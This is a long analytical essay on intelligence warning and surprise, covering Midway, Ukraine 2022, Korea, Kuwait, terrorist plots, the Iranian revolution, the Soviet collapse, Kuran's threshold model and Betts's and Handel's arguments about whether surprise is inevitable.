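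Acting on the warning also suited Nimitz. The two countries were already at war and he had to deploy his carriers somewhere, so nobody had to persuade him to abandon a policy or start a war. War on the Rocks notes that in the Navy's pre-war exercises, the side that found and attacked the other's carrier first generally won. A smaller fleet that knew where to wait therefore had a good chance of beating a larger one. Nimitz still took a serious risk, because a mistake would have left the South Pacific exposed.

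### The invasion of Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence services had a harder task in 2021 because they were predicting the start of a war. In October, American officials briefed President Biden on intelligence about a planned large-scale Russian attack on Ukraine. They had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and learned that Russia's leaders believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. By December, they estimated that Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could have 175,000 there by early 2022.

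Physical evidence supported the secret reports. After a big exercise that September, Russia did not send some of the units or their ammunition home. Satellite photographs showed the supporting units that an army needs for a long operation. Later, Russia moved blood supplies forward and set up field hospitals near the border. An army on exercise has little use for stored blood, so these were much stronger signals than the tanks.

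The Americans judged until well into the new year that Putin had not made a final decision and would make it late, which seems to have been correct. They were less accurate about the date. Officials suggested 20 January and then 16 February, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

Washington and London also published much of what they knew, which officials called "prebuttal". In January 2022 they announced that Russian intelligence was recruiting former Ukrainian officials for a puppet government. Before the invasion, Britain's defence ministry posted a map of likely attack routes that proved largely right. Both governments wanted to spoil Russia's excuses for war and win over doubting allies. The disclosures did not stop Putin, but they gave Western governments time to agree on sanctions, and the intelligence strengthened the case in London for sending the anti-tank missiles that helped Ukraine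 in the first weeks. The tactic worked because the predictions came true. If Putin had called off the invasion, the same announcements would have looked like another false alarm.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted the warning

French military intelligence had watched the build-up closely and agreed about the number of troops, but not about their purpose. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services expected a conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too. They changed their minds only on the evening before the attack, after receiving intelligence from allies. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

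Memories of Iraq made the American warning less persuasive. In 2003 the United States had justified its invasion with detailed claims about weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Ikani quotes a French insider who said his colleagues considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". Washington's failure to foresee the sudden fall of Kabul in August 2021 was a more recent reason for doubt.

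It was reasonable to trust the Americans less after Iraq, but the French and Germans could check that the 2022 warning about Ukraine was different. Commercial satellite companies were publishing photographs of the Russian army, while the 2003 evidence had come from secret sources and concerned hidden weapons. The US government was also trying to prevent a war in 2022, so it lacked the motive to exaggerate that it had in 2003, when it wanted one.

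President Zelensky doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion and feared the effects of preparing for one. He told Biden in January to "calm down the messaging" because talk of war was causing panic in the markets. Ukraine later put the cost of that panic at over $15 billion. He also argued that Russia would find the country easier to conquer if people fled in fear. His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but met political resistance. Ukrainian officials later complained that the Americans had given them conclusions without much supporting detail.

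Ukraine's generals mostly expected Russia to attack in the east, where there had been fighting since 2014. They took the Russian troops north of Kyiv for a diversion, partly because the ground there seemed unsuitable for an offensive. When Russia invaded, its troops outnumbered the Ukrainians in the north by about 12 to 1. But the Ukrainian army had quietly moved many aircraft and air-defence units away from their usual bases, which helped them survive the first strikes. The move did not alarm the public, and it was worthwhile even if Zelensky doubted that Russia would invade.

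### What the Americans and British got wrong

The Americans and British predicted the invasion but expected Ukraine to lose quickly. American officials thought Kyiv could easily fall, and Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that the country would last four or five days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight.

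Analysts underestimated Ukraine's ability to resist the Russian invasion. They could count Russian tanks from the air but could not measure morale, training or the quality of command that way, and they may have been reluctant to trust another ally so soon after the Afghan army collapsed. Russia's leaders also underestimated Ukraine and sent supplies for only a few days. Some critics argue that Western governments would have sent more weapons sooner if they had expected Ukraine to hold out.

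Ikani's verdict that the American warning succeeded is fair about whether Russia would invade. American agencies' analysis of how the war would go was much worse. The warning reached Kyiv in time, but the government there was largely unreceptive, so the political response should be judged separately for each government.

### Surprise despite warning

Richard Betts uses "surprise despite warning" for cases in which leaders are warned but fail to respond in time. They delay because a response is expensive, might provoke the enemy, or would contradict a policy they are committed to. All three reasons were present in Kyiv, and they also appear in two earlier American cases.

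In early October 1950, with American troops about to enter North Korea, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would fight if they did. Washington considered the ambassador unreliable and the threat a bluff. On 15 October General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, assured President Truman that China was very unlikely to intervene. Chinese soldiers attacked his troops later that month, then disappeared into the mountains. MacArthur resumed his advance on 24 November, and a much larger Chinese force struck the next day.

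Halting would have meant giving up the unification of Korea when it seemed almost complete. MacArthur's staff also gave him little reason to hesitate. One of the reviewers in Jervis and colleagues argues that his authoritarian style discouraged disagreement and that he and his subordinates reinforced one another's confidence. The intelligence agencies were also partly to blame, since on 12 October the CIA had called full-scale Chinese intervention a "continuing possibility" but "not probable in 1950". Copple cites research that credits the agencies with unambiguous warning in Korea, but the evidence changed too much between October and mid-November to support that description.

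In July 1990 Iraq massed troops on its border with Kuwait during a dispute over oil and debt. Most American analysts expected Saddam Hussein to bargain or, at most, seize some territory. Charles Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning, disagreed. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war" that put the chance of Iraqi military action at about 60 per cent, and on 1 August, the day before Iraq invaded, he issued a "warning of attack".

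For years the United States had tried to moderate Saddam's behaviour through trade and diplomacy, and a public threat would have meant admitting that the policy had failed. Egypt's president and Jordan's king assured Washington that Saddam would not invade Kuwait. Officials settled for a small air exercise with the United Arab Emirates. An explicit threat might not have changed Saddam's mind, and a week was too short to send an army. But the government had a serious warning that included a probability, and it used little of the time it had.

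Delay is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage, and mobilising costs 5 units and halves the damage. Mobilising is then worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds 10 per cent. If mobilising also frightens the neighbour and adds ten percentage points to the chance of attack, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. Leaders who fear provocation therefore have good reason to want stronger evidence, but only for steps the neighbour would notice and find threatening. Moving air-defence units to new positions inside the country is unlikely to be such a step.

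### Vague words and the wait for certainty

A leader reluctant to act can usually find some comfort in a vague estimate. The CIA's phrase "continuing possibility" in October 1950 would have fitted almost any outcome. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

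Modern intelligence reports include a level of confidence, which is supposed to describe the quality of the evidence. Copple says many readers in the rest of government do not understand this, but Copple's own account treats high confidence as though it meant that an attack was very likely. An analyst can have high confidence that the chance of war is only 10 per cent, or low confidence that it is 60 per cent. In the second case, a minister may wrongly take "low" to mean that war is unlikely.

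Some military plans depend on "unambiguous warning", meaning evidence that leaves no doubt. Copple watched a group of American officers try for more than 90 minutes to define the term. Each proposed a sign that would make war certain, but the others rejected it, and the group disagreed more at the end than at the start.

Even if "unambiguous warning" were well defined, a plan that waits for it may begin too late. Douglas Nicoll, a British official who studied past surprises in the early 1980s, found that an attacker may plan and train for up to a year but need only a short period for final mobilisation and deployment. The order to attack can go out only hours before the first shot. Copple recommends plans that start from ambiguous evidence, based on how ready the enemy is to fight. The American military has recently begun to replace "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" warning with "warning of war"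 and "warning of attack", the labels Allen used in 1990. These are better because they describe what the enemy is doing, but Allen's experience shows that leaders may still fail to act on a clearly labelled warning.

### Dahl's evidence from failed terrorist plots

Midway is one of the main cases behind Dahl's view that a successful warning requires both precise, tactical intelligence and receptive leaders. Ukraine also fits this view, because American intelligence described Russia's invasion plan in detail and the president accepted the warning.

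Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. In 15 cases the attackers tried and failed, in 9 they gave up, and in 24 the cause of failure was unknown or disputed. Police, soldiers or intelligence officers stopped the other 128. The next table shows what helped them do so, and a plot can appear in more than one row.

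| What helped to stop the plot | 89 plots inside the United States | 39 plots abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or online posts | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police | 8 | 1 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

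Inside the United States, some form of human source, often an ordinary citizen, helped in about three-quarters of the cases. In January 2006 a group of men took a video to an electronics shop in New Jersey to be copied to DVD. An employee saw that it showed them firing what he thought were automatic rifles, worried about it overnight, and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before arresting the men, who had been planning to attack the Fort Dix army base. Dahl concludes that agencies stop plots by collecting more information about particular people, and only rarely by finding a hidden pattern in what they already have.

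He acknowledges that his figures can't prove this, because he counted only plots that failed. Informants may be just as common in plots that succeed. The FBI had an informant close to the group behind the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, but dropped him in 1992 after a dispute over whether he would wear a recording device. It rehired him after the bombing, and he then exposed a second plot, to blow up the United Nations building and two road tunnels in New York. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 policy brief by Dahl, uses the second plot to show that informants work. It also suggests why they work only some of the time, since the bombing had made senior officials more willing to listen.

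The list may also include some plots that would have come to nothing. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, but investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack. Defence lawyers often argue that an informant encouraged the crime. If they are sometimes right, some informants get credit for stopping plots they helped to create.

A fairer test would compare foiled plots with successful ones. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a later project that set out to make that comparison for 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries from 1993 to 2017.

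The Fort Dix case also suggests that officials often have to be receptive to a warning before it becomes precise. The shop employee's tip was vague, and somebody had to take it seriously before the FBI could learn what the men were planning. At Midway, too, the Navy took a partial reading seriously enough to run the water test. In both cases officials obtained precise intelligence because they had already acted on something weaker, so Dahl's formula should not be read as advice to wait for precision.

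### The same leaders before and after a surprise

Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott put more emphasis on the people who receive intelligence. Their book *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017) compares two events in each of three wars:

- Stalin ignored warnings of the German invasion in June 1941. That autumn he accepted intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia, and moved troops from there to defend Moscow.
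- American leaders failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, and then failed to foresee China's intervention that autumn.
- Israel misjudged the Egyptian and Syrian attack on 6 October 1973. On 12 October Mossad officers broke with normal procedure to get a message to their chief, who was meeting Golda Meir and her closest advisers. It reported that Egypt was preparing a new offensive, and the army had time to get ready for it.

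Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute the results to whether leaders learned from the first surprise. They think open-minded people learn, while narcissists and people who badly want a definite answer tend not to.

Comparing events within one war is useful because the country, the enemy and many of the officials stay the same. But the leader's personality also stays much the same, so Stalin's character cannot explain why he failed in June and succeeded in the autumn, and learning has to explain it. Dahl, reviewing the book in Jervis and colleagues, finds little direct evidence that Stalin learned. The main sign of learning is that he ignored the first warnings and heeded the later intelligence, which is the difference that learning is supposed to explain. Another reviewer notes that MacArthur had less to do with the first Korean failure than with the second, which weakens that comparison.

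The second decision in each pair was also easier. By October 1941 Stalin was fighting for survival, and the report about Japan was good news because it let him move troops he needed. By 12 October 1973 Israel had already mobilised, so it no longer had to worry about the economic disruption or diplomatic embarrassment of doing so. Leaders may have responded better in both cases simply because they were already at war.

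### Applying the explanations before the outcome is known

An explanation of why warnings succeed helps an official only if he can apply it before he knows whether the attack will come. He can check whether a report gives the attacker, target, method and time, but a precise report can still be false. Before the Iraq war, a defector described mobile biological weapons laboratories in convincing detail, and American leaders were very willing to believe him. This met both of Dahl's conditions, precision and receptive leaders, but the laboratories did not exist. Dahl's theory is therefore more useful for predicting when leaders will act on a warning than for deciding when they should.

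Receptivity is harder to judge beforehand. If the only evidence that a leader was receptive is that he acted, the theory can't be proved wrong. One solution is to ask him in advance what he would do if field hospitals appeared at the border, then compare his answer with what he does when they appear. His answer might also show that he has no way to respond. A review from Air University Press makes a related criticism of Dahl, who does not explain what American leaders could have done to prevent the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, even if they had been willing to listen.

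Psychologists have a questionnaire designed to measure one personality trait, the desire for definite answers, and a government could use it when appointing intelligence chiefs. Bar-Joseph and McDermott recommend better screening of this kind and advise citizens to vote for leaders who seem balanced and open to change. But historians who describe Zeira or MacArthur as closed-minded already know how badly their decisions turned out, so hindsight may bias their descriptions. A sounder test would have people rate officials from earlier records, without knowing what happened next, and check whether the ratings predict who heeds a warning.

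The burden of responding is easier to assess in advance than receptivity or character. Nimitz only had to choose where to send ships that were going to fight anyway, and Biden could publish intelligence and arm Ukraine without sending American troops into battle. MacArthur would have had to stop an advance that seemed close to victory, and Zelensky would have had to damage his economy. These few cases suggest that leaders accept a warning more readily when responding requires less of them, which is another argument for graded alerts that begin with easy, unprovocative precautions.

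## Surprises without an attacker: Iran and the Soviet Union

American codebreakers could find out that Japan would attack Midway because Japanese officers had already decided to, but nobody had set a date for the Iranian revolution. A spy in the household of its leader, the exiled cleric Ayatollah Khomeini, would probably have reported that the Shah was safe. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, adds that as late as December Khomeini's aides were looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired in April. The Shah left Iran in January 1979.

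Joseph Nye, a political scientist who chaired the US National Intelligence Council, distinguished secrets from mysteries in *Peering into the Future* (1994). A secret is something somebody knows, so a spy or a satellite might discover it. A mystery is something nobody knows, often because it depends on choices people have not yet made. In 1985 the number of Soviet missiles was a secret, and whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1995 was a mystery.

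A leader's decision to attack is a secret that spies can discover, but a mass revolt may involve no such secret, because millions of people decide separately, some of them on the day, after seeing what their neighbours do. Better spying can still uncover facts that help in forecasting a revolt. Washington did not know that French doctors had been treating the Shah for cancer since 1974. Knowing this would have cast doubt on forecasts of a long reign, but it would not have shown that a revolution was coming.

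### Iran and the Shah's willingness to use force

The protests grew through 1978. In August the CIA wrote that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". On 8 September troops fired on a crowd in Tehran. Later that month the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to "remain actively in power over the next ten years". By the end of October strikes had crippled the oil industry, and the Shah fell less than four months after the agency's forecast.

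The CIA asked Robert Jervis to find out what had gone wrong in its analysis of Iran. His internal review, finished in 1979 and later published in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), covers mid-1977 to early November 1978. He traced much of the failure to one assumption. Because the Shah had a large, loyal army and a feared secret police, SAVAK, analysts expected him to use them in full if the protests ever threatened his throne. When he kept mixing limited force with concessions instead, they took this as a sign that he did not feel threatened, and they thought he knew his country better than they did.

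An invented example shows how much depended on the assumption. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the Shah is in serious danger, and assumes he would order an all-out crackdown only if he were. The analyst then sees no crackdown.

| Chance that the Shah would order a crackdown if he were in danger | Chance that he is in danger, given that he has not ordered one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
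| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

An analyst who trusted the Shah's nerve would find his restraint very reassuring, while one who doubted it would learn almost nothing from it. Events could not easily settle which analyst was right, because a ruthless Shah and an irresolute one would both hold back while the protests were small. They would behave differently only once the protests had become dangerous, which would be too late for a useful warning. Jervis criticizes analysts for not noticing this. They could have told their readers that the forecast rested on a belief about the Shah's character that the daily reporting could not test.

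The CIA also had only a few people working on Iranian politics, American officials had little contact with the religious opposition, and hardly anyone thought that a cleric could lead a modern revolution. Jervis thought that better analysis of the same material should have made analysts less confident that the Shah would survive, but would not have led them to forecast his fall with confidence.

This is a fair standard, because the people closest to events did no better. Kuran notes that the Soviet Union backed the Shah until the last few weeks of his rule, and that Iran's own pro-Soviet Communists thought the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. In May 1978 the Empress asked who Khomeini was. The Shah may not have known what he would do in an emergency. He later wrote that a king could not save his throne by shedding his countrymen's blood, but he had been deposed by then and had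 reason to remember his decisions that way.

### The report that Israel saw it coming

Israel may have done better, but accounts differ. Avner Barnea, writing for INSS and relying on a 2013 article by Uri Bar-Joseph, says that the Mossad warned Prime Minister Menachem Begin and his foreign and defence ministers a year ahead that the Shah would fall, and that Israel stockpiled oil as a result. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, lists Israel with the United States, Britain and France among the countries whose services did not know how much influence the opposition had. He blames their reliance on SAVAK, which would not have admitted to foreigners, or even to the Shah, that it had failed at its main task.

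The two accounts may describe different people. Accounts of the Israeli warning usually credit Uri Lubrani, who headed Israel's mission in Tehran, and a diplomat can reach a conclusion that intelligence analysts at home do not share. These accounts differ on how long he expected the Shah to last; in some, it was several years. If so, he recognised that the regime was weak but did not foresee how soon it would fall. His warning was still useful because Israel bought much of its oil from Iran, and filling storage tanks made sense whether the Shah had one year left or five.

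### What the CIA said about the Soviet Union

The argument over whether the CIA foresaw the Soviet collapse mixes up three forecasts: that the economy would decline, that the decline would become a political crisis, and that the state would cease to exist.

The CIA estimated that Soviet economic growth slowed from about 5 per cent a year in the late 1960s to about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the agency's Soviet analysis for much of the 1980s, collected its reports in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996) to show that it had been describing the slowdown since the mid-1970s. But critics, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, argued that the agency had greatly exaggerated the economy's size. It put Soviet output at about half of America's, while some economists put it at a third or less.

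Both can be right, since an estimate can get the growth rate right and the size wrong. But the size mattered for judging how long the system could last. In the late 1980s the agency thought the armed forces consumed about 16 per cent of Soviet output. If it was right about military spending but the economy was only two-thirds as large as it believed, the armed forces actually consumed about 24 per cent.

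Later assessments of the CIA have been more favourable than Moynihan's, and on Soviet decline its defenders have the better case. A panel of economists who reviewed the agency's estimates for a congressional committee in 1991 thought it had tracked the slowdown well, but had more doubts about its comparisons with the American economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison broadly supported its growth figures in 1998. In 2018 the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that Western specialists, including those at the CIA, had understood the Soviet Union's economic trouble long before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

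The political forecasts were worse until 1989. In May 1988 the US intelligence agencies saw little chance of a serious challenge to Communist rule in Eastern Europe over the next five years. They assumed that the ruling parties, or Moscow, would use force, as they had in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981. Analysts had made the same assumption about the Shah, but the historical record supported it much better in Eastern Europe. Unlike in Iran, some evidence against the assumption arrived in time. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that nations should be free to choose their own systems, and announced that he was withdrawing troops and tanks from Eastern Europe. Withdrawing tanks was a more informative signal than the speech because it made a later crackdown harder.

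That same month MacEachin told a Senate committee that his office had never really studied the Soviet Union as a country whose politics might be transformed. If it had forecast such a change, he said, "people would have been calling for my head". This testimony is relevant to his later defence of the record, because an office that expects ridicule for a forecast will tend not to make it, however good its economic data.

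From 1989 the warnings became much sharper. In September a CIA paper argued that Gorbachev's reforms were likely to bring growing instability and perhaps a coup. In November all the agencies took a calmer view in a joint estimate, but the CIA's head of analysis formally dissented and predicted more upheaval. A year later, the agencies wrote, "No end to the Soviet domestic crisis is in sight." In April 1991 the CIA's Soviet office reported that economic crisis and independence movements were "breaking down the Soviet empire and system of governance". It also warned that hardliners were preparing to use force, and they attempted a coup in August.

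The agencies came close to forecasting the end of the Soviet state itself. Their mid-1991 estimate described a revolution that would probably "sweep the Communist Party from power" within five years. It set out several possible futures, including a looser union and a violent break-up. The Party lost power within weeks of the August coup, and the Soviet Union ended in December with far less bloodshed than in the agencies' worst case.

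In *The CIA Vindicated* (1995), Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified reports like these to argue that the agency had predicted the collapse. Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, had written in 1991 of the "enormity of this failure to forecast the magnitude of the Soviet crisis". Part of the disagreement is about dates. Berkowitz and Richelson are persuasive about 1989 to 1991, when the warnings were clear and Soviet leaders were also alarmed. On 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall came down, the Soviet leadership heard the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, report on plans for secession in the Baltic republics and did not discuss Germany at all, according to The New York Review of Books. Ryzhkov said, "I smell an overall collapse."

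Turner's charge better fits the years before 1989, when fewer people expected trouble and a warning would therefore have been more useful. Collecting the agency's best sentences also invites hindsight, as searching the Pearl Harbor files did. The joint estimates are a better test because they were what the agencies together chose to tell the president.

### Ten people and a hidden majority

Most people may dislike a government while few of them show it, and then they might all show it at once. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the revolutions of 1989, explains this by distinguishing people's private preferences from their public ones. Someone who hates the regime may still march in its parades, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

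His example is a society of ten people. Each has a threshold, which is the share of society that must already oppose the government in public before he will too. In the first society the thresholds, in per cent, are:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person protests regardless of what others do, so public opposition is 10 per cent. The second will join only if it reaches 20 per cent, so he stays at home, as does everyone else, and the society looks calm apart from one protester.

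Now the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and his threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent, so one protester is enough to bring him out. With two people protesting, opposition is 20 per cent, which brings out the third person. That makes 30 per cent, which brings out the fourth, and so on until everyone but the tenth person is protesting.

Kuran then changes one number. In the second society the third person's threshold is 30 instead of 20:

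0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

It also starts with one protester. The second person has the same bad day and joins, but two protesters are not enough for the third person to join, so the revolt stops there.

| | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters before the incident | 1 | 1 |
| Average threshold before the incident | 47% | 48% |
| Protesters after the same incident | 9 | 2 |

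Counting protesters beforehand would show no difference between the two societies, and even a perfectly honest survey would show almost the same average discontent. To forecast the result, an observer would need to know the exact threshold of one unremarkable person and that this person's neighbour was about to have an argument at a government office. The people themselves don't know this about one another, so it is a mystery and not a secret. *Tipping Points*, a set of lecture slides, gives a starker example of a classroom where every student will revolt as soon as one other does, so nobody revolts unless one student becomes slightly angrier, and then they all do.

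The model also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once nine people are in the street, they can safely describe years of grievances, and some who were content will pretend they had them too. Historians then have many causes to cite, few of which anyone could have observed before the revolution.

### Predicting fragility instead of timing

An analyst cannot say when the second person will have his bad day, but he may be able to tell which kind of society he is watching. Suppose an incident of this kind has a 5 per cent chance in any year. The first society then has about a 40 per cent chance of a mass revolt within ten years, but only about 0.4 per cent in any particular month. The ten-year risk is a good reason for an ally to find other oil suppliers, get to know the opposition and avoid depending on bases there, but the monthly risk would rarely justify evacuating an embassy.

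In a 1989 article, Kuran proposes a measure of this fragility, which he calls revolutionary potential. It is the size of the shift that a revolt would bring minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start one, with both expressed as fractions of the largest possible shift. He calculates it for several imaginary societies, including the four below, in which nobody publicly opposes the government.

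| Society | Expected opposition needed to start a revolt | Opposition after a revolt | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little private discontent | No amount is enough | None | 0 |
| More discontent | Over 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Opposition also better able to reward its supporters | Over 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Still more discontent | Over 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

Nobody can calculate this number for a real country, because it depends on the hidden preferences. But the reasoning suggests that discontent alone is a poor guide. Kuran cites a study of France from 1830 to 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and the level of collective violence. It also matters whether the government can still reward loyalty and punish dissent, and whether people believe it can. Analysts can see some of that from outside.

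Syria is a recent case. Bar argues that Bashar al-Assad's government survived on Russian air power and on ground forces from Iran and its ally Hezbollah. By late 2024, Russia had withdrawn most of its aircraft, Israel had killed Hezbollah's leaders, and Iran was unwilling to risk another defeat. That December, rebels took the country within days, surprising nearly every intelligence service. The loss of support was visible beforehand, but many Western officials had thought Assad was finished in 2012, and he lasted twelve more years. Calling a regime fragile is useful only if the analyst also says what keeps it in power and reports when that changes.

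### Objections to the model

An obvious objection is that the model can explain any outcome. If people revolt, their thresholds must have been low, and if they don't, their thresholds must have been high. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, answers that a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, would refute his claim that revolutions will keep surprising us. Such a theory would not show whether hidden preferences are the reason for the surprises. Researchers can test that separately by comparing what people say openly with how they answer anonymous surveys or vote in secret ballots.

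Some people did foresee the Soviet collapse, in a sense. The sociologist Randall Collins argued in the early 1980s that the Soviet empire had overextended itself and would break up over the following decades. He was right about the breakup but gave no date near 1991, so his success supports the idea that fragility can be forecast without contradicting Kuran's claim about timing. It is also only one success, and forecasters who predicted the fall of governments that are still in power have attracted less attention.

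A second objection is that the ten people know exactly how many others are protesting, while real citizens see only their own street and whatever the censors allow. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) tested the theory in computer simulations and found that it could reproduce the real pattern of rare but sweeping revolts only after crucial refinements. The chance of a revolt depended heavily on how much people knew about everyone else's behaviour. That dependence makes the exact arithmetic less believable, but it gives analysts signs to watch for, such as a government losing its ability to hide protests in one city from people in another.

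The model also leaves out organisers. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) describes a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that many others hate the government too. His model has two possible outcomes. In one, revolution may happen, and in the other it certainly won't. Economic and social conditions affect mobilisation only in the first. If he is right, an intelligence service should study the people trying to start the revolt as well as the public mood, and those people do have plans that a spy can steal. Khomeini's network was openly hostile to the Shah long before the crowds joined it.

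The most important omission for warning is that the ten people face no army. Suppose that soldiers open fire when four people are protesting, and everyone's threshold rises by 20 points. The fourth person goes home, then the third, until nobody is left. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing and the government survived. On 9 October that year about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, the East German security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. A forecaster who had known every citizen's threshold in China, East Germany or the Shah's Iran would still have needed to know what the rulers would order and whether the soldiers would obey.

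Hidden preferences explain events in East Germany, where public obedience vanished within weeks, better than they explain the end of the Soviet Union. By 1990 Soviet citizens could already criticise the government and vote in contested elections. In March 1991 about 70 per cent of voters in Ukraine supported keeping a reformed union, and in December more than 90 per cent voted for independence. Opinion may have moved less than these figures suggest, because the questions differed and Ukrainians had also endorsed their republic's sovereignty in March. But the August coup came between the two votes and seems to have changed what many people wanted, so even a perfect survey of private opinion that spring would have pointed to the wrong result.

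## Whether surprise can be avoided in principle

Some scholars of warning conclude that surprise is inevitable. That word can stand for three different claims:

- Some surprises will always happen.
- Nobody could have prevented any particular surprise.
- Nothing can make surprises rarer.

Suppose that enemies try to surprise a country 20 times in a century, and its intelligence service misses one attack in ten. The country can expect two surprises and has only a 12 per cent chance of avoiding any. If the service halves its miss rate, the country can expect one surprise, and its chance of avoiding any is still only 36 per cent. In either case, the service might have caught any one of the attacks it missed. Evidence that some surprise is likely is therefore not evidence that surprises cannot be made rarer, or that any particular one was unavoidable.

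### Betts's case for inevitable failure

The best-known argument that intelligence failures are inevitable is Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). Betts argues that the evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, because there is too little of it or because it conflicts. An analyst who simplifies the evidence may mislead his readers, but if he hedges, leaders can interpret his report to suit their policy.

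Betts believes leaders make the most serious mistakes. They often dismiss correct estimates, and they have little time to examine their own assumptions. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

Governments reform after a disaster, but the reforms take time and money and tend to decay. An essay on the website E-IR applies this to al-Qaeda, noting that American agencies went on wide alert for attacks around the start of 2000 but did not repeat the effort in the summer of 2001.

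The last premise is that each remedy brings a new error.

| Remedy | Error it is meant to cure | New error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Dismissing a real threat | Constant alarms are expensive and dull attention |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Unexamined agreement | Leaders discount dissent that is somebody's job |
| Have several agencies argue their case | One view shuts out the rest | Leaders who are not experts pick the view they like |
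| Merge agencies | Scattered information | Fewer independent analyses |
| Share secrets more widely | Warnings that never reach the right person | A spy inside the government can steal more |

FAS's *In Print* (2007) gives Betts's example of the last trade-off. After 11 September, American reformers wanted agencies to share more information, although a decade earlier they had wanted less sharing because the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had turned out to be a Russian spy.

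In October 1973, officials disregarded alarming raw reports because analysts had concluded in their finished estimates that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers did the opposite, concentrating on the latest raw reports and neglecting the finished analysis. A rule to always trust raw reports, or always trust finished analysis, would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other.

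This is a strong argument that some surprises will always happen, but it does not show that they can't become rarer. Betts concedes that modest reforms "may reduce the probability of error". Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* for a CIA journal, quotes him as calling the deepest obstacles "extraordinarily resistant" but "not immune to defeat". A general argument about ambiguity and busy leaders also cannot show that a particular failure had to happen. Eli Zeira, for example, could have switched on his listening devices despite both.

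The argument is also stronger against some remedies than others. Assuming the worst only lowers the warning threshold, so it must increase false alarms to reduce misses. Better evidence can reduce misses without increasing false alarms. The water test before Midway made American codebreakers much surer of the target, with almost no drawback. According to Dujmovic, Betts himself thought the main intelligence failure before 11 September was that agencies had collected too little unambiguous information. That view is hard to reconcile with his usual emphasis on leaders, and it suggests that collecting better evidence is a remedy his list of trade-offs does not rule out.

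### Handel's risk paradox

Michael Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, summarized his pessimism about avoiding surprise in five paradoxes. The most influential is that "the greater the risk, the smaller it becomes". A defender thinks nobody would attempt such a risky attack and does not prepare for it, which makes the attack much safer for the attacker.

Suppose a raid has an 80 per cent chance of success against unready troops and a 5 per cent chance against alert ones. If the troops are alert on nine days in ten, a raid on a random day has a 12.5 per cent chance of success. If their commander finds the idea of a raid so absurd that they are alert on only one day in ten, the chance rises to 72.5 per cent.

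Defenders can be wrong to ignore a plan they correctly judge to be foolish, because the enemy may still try it. Wirtz's *Theory of Surprise*, a lecture based on Handel's work, cites the 1968 Tet offensive. Most American analysts dismissed reports that North Vietnam planned to start a popular revolt in the South because they judged, correctly, that southerners would not rebel, but North Vietnam attacked anyway.

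Wirtz adds that the paradox mainly concerns weak attackers, who have to gamble on surprise because they would lose a straightforward fight. It therefore explains Pearl Harbor better than the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, where the attacker was far stronger than its victim.

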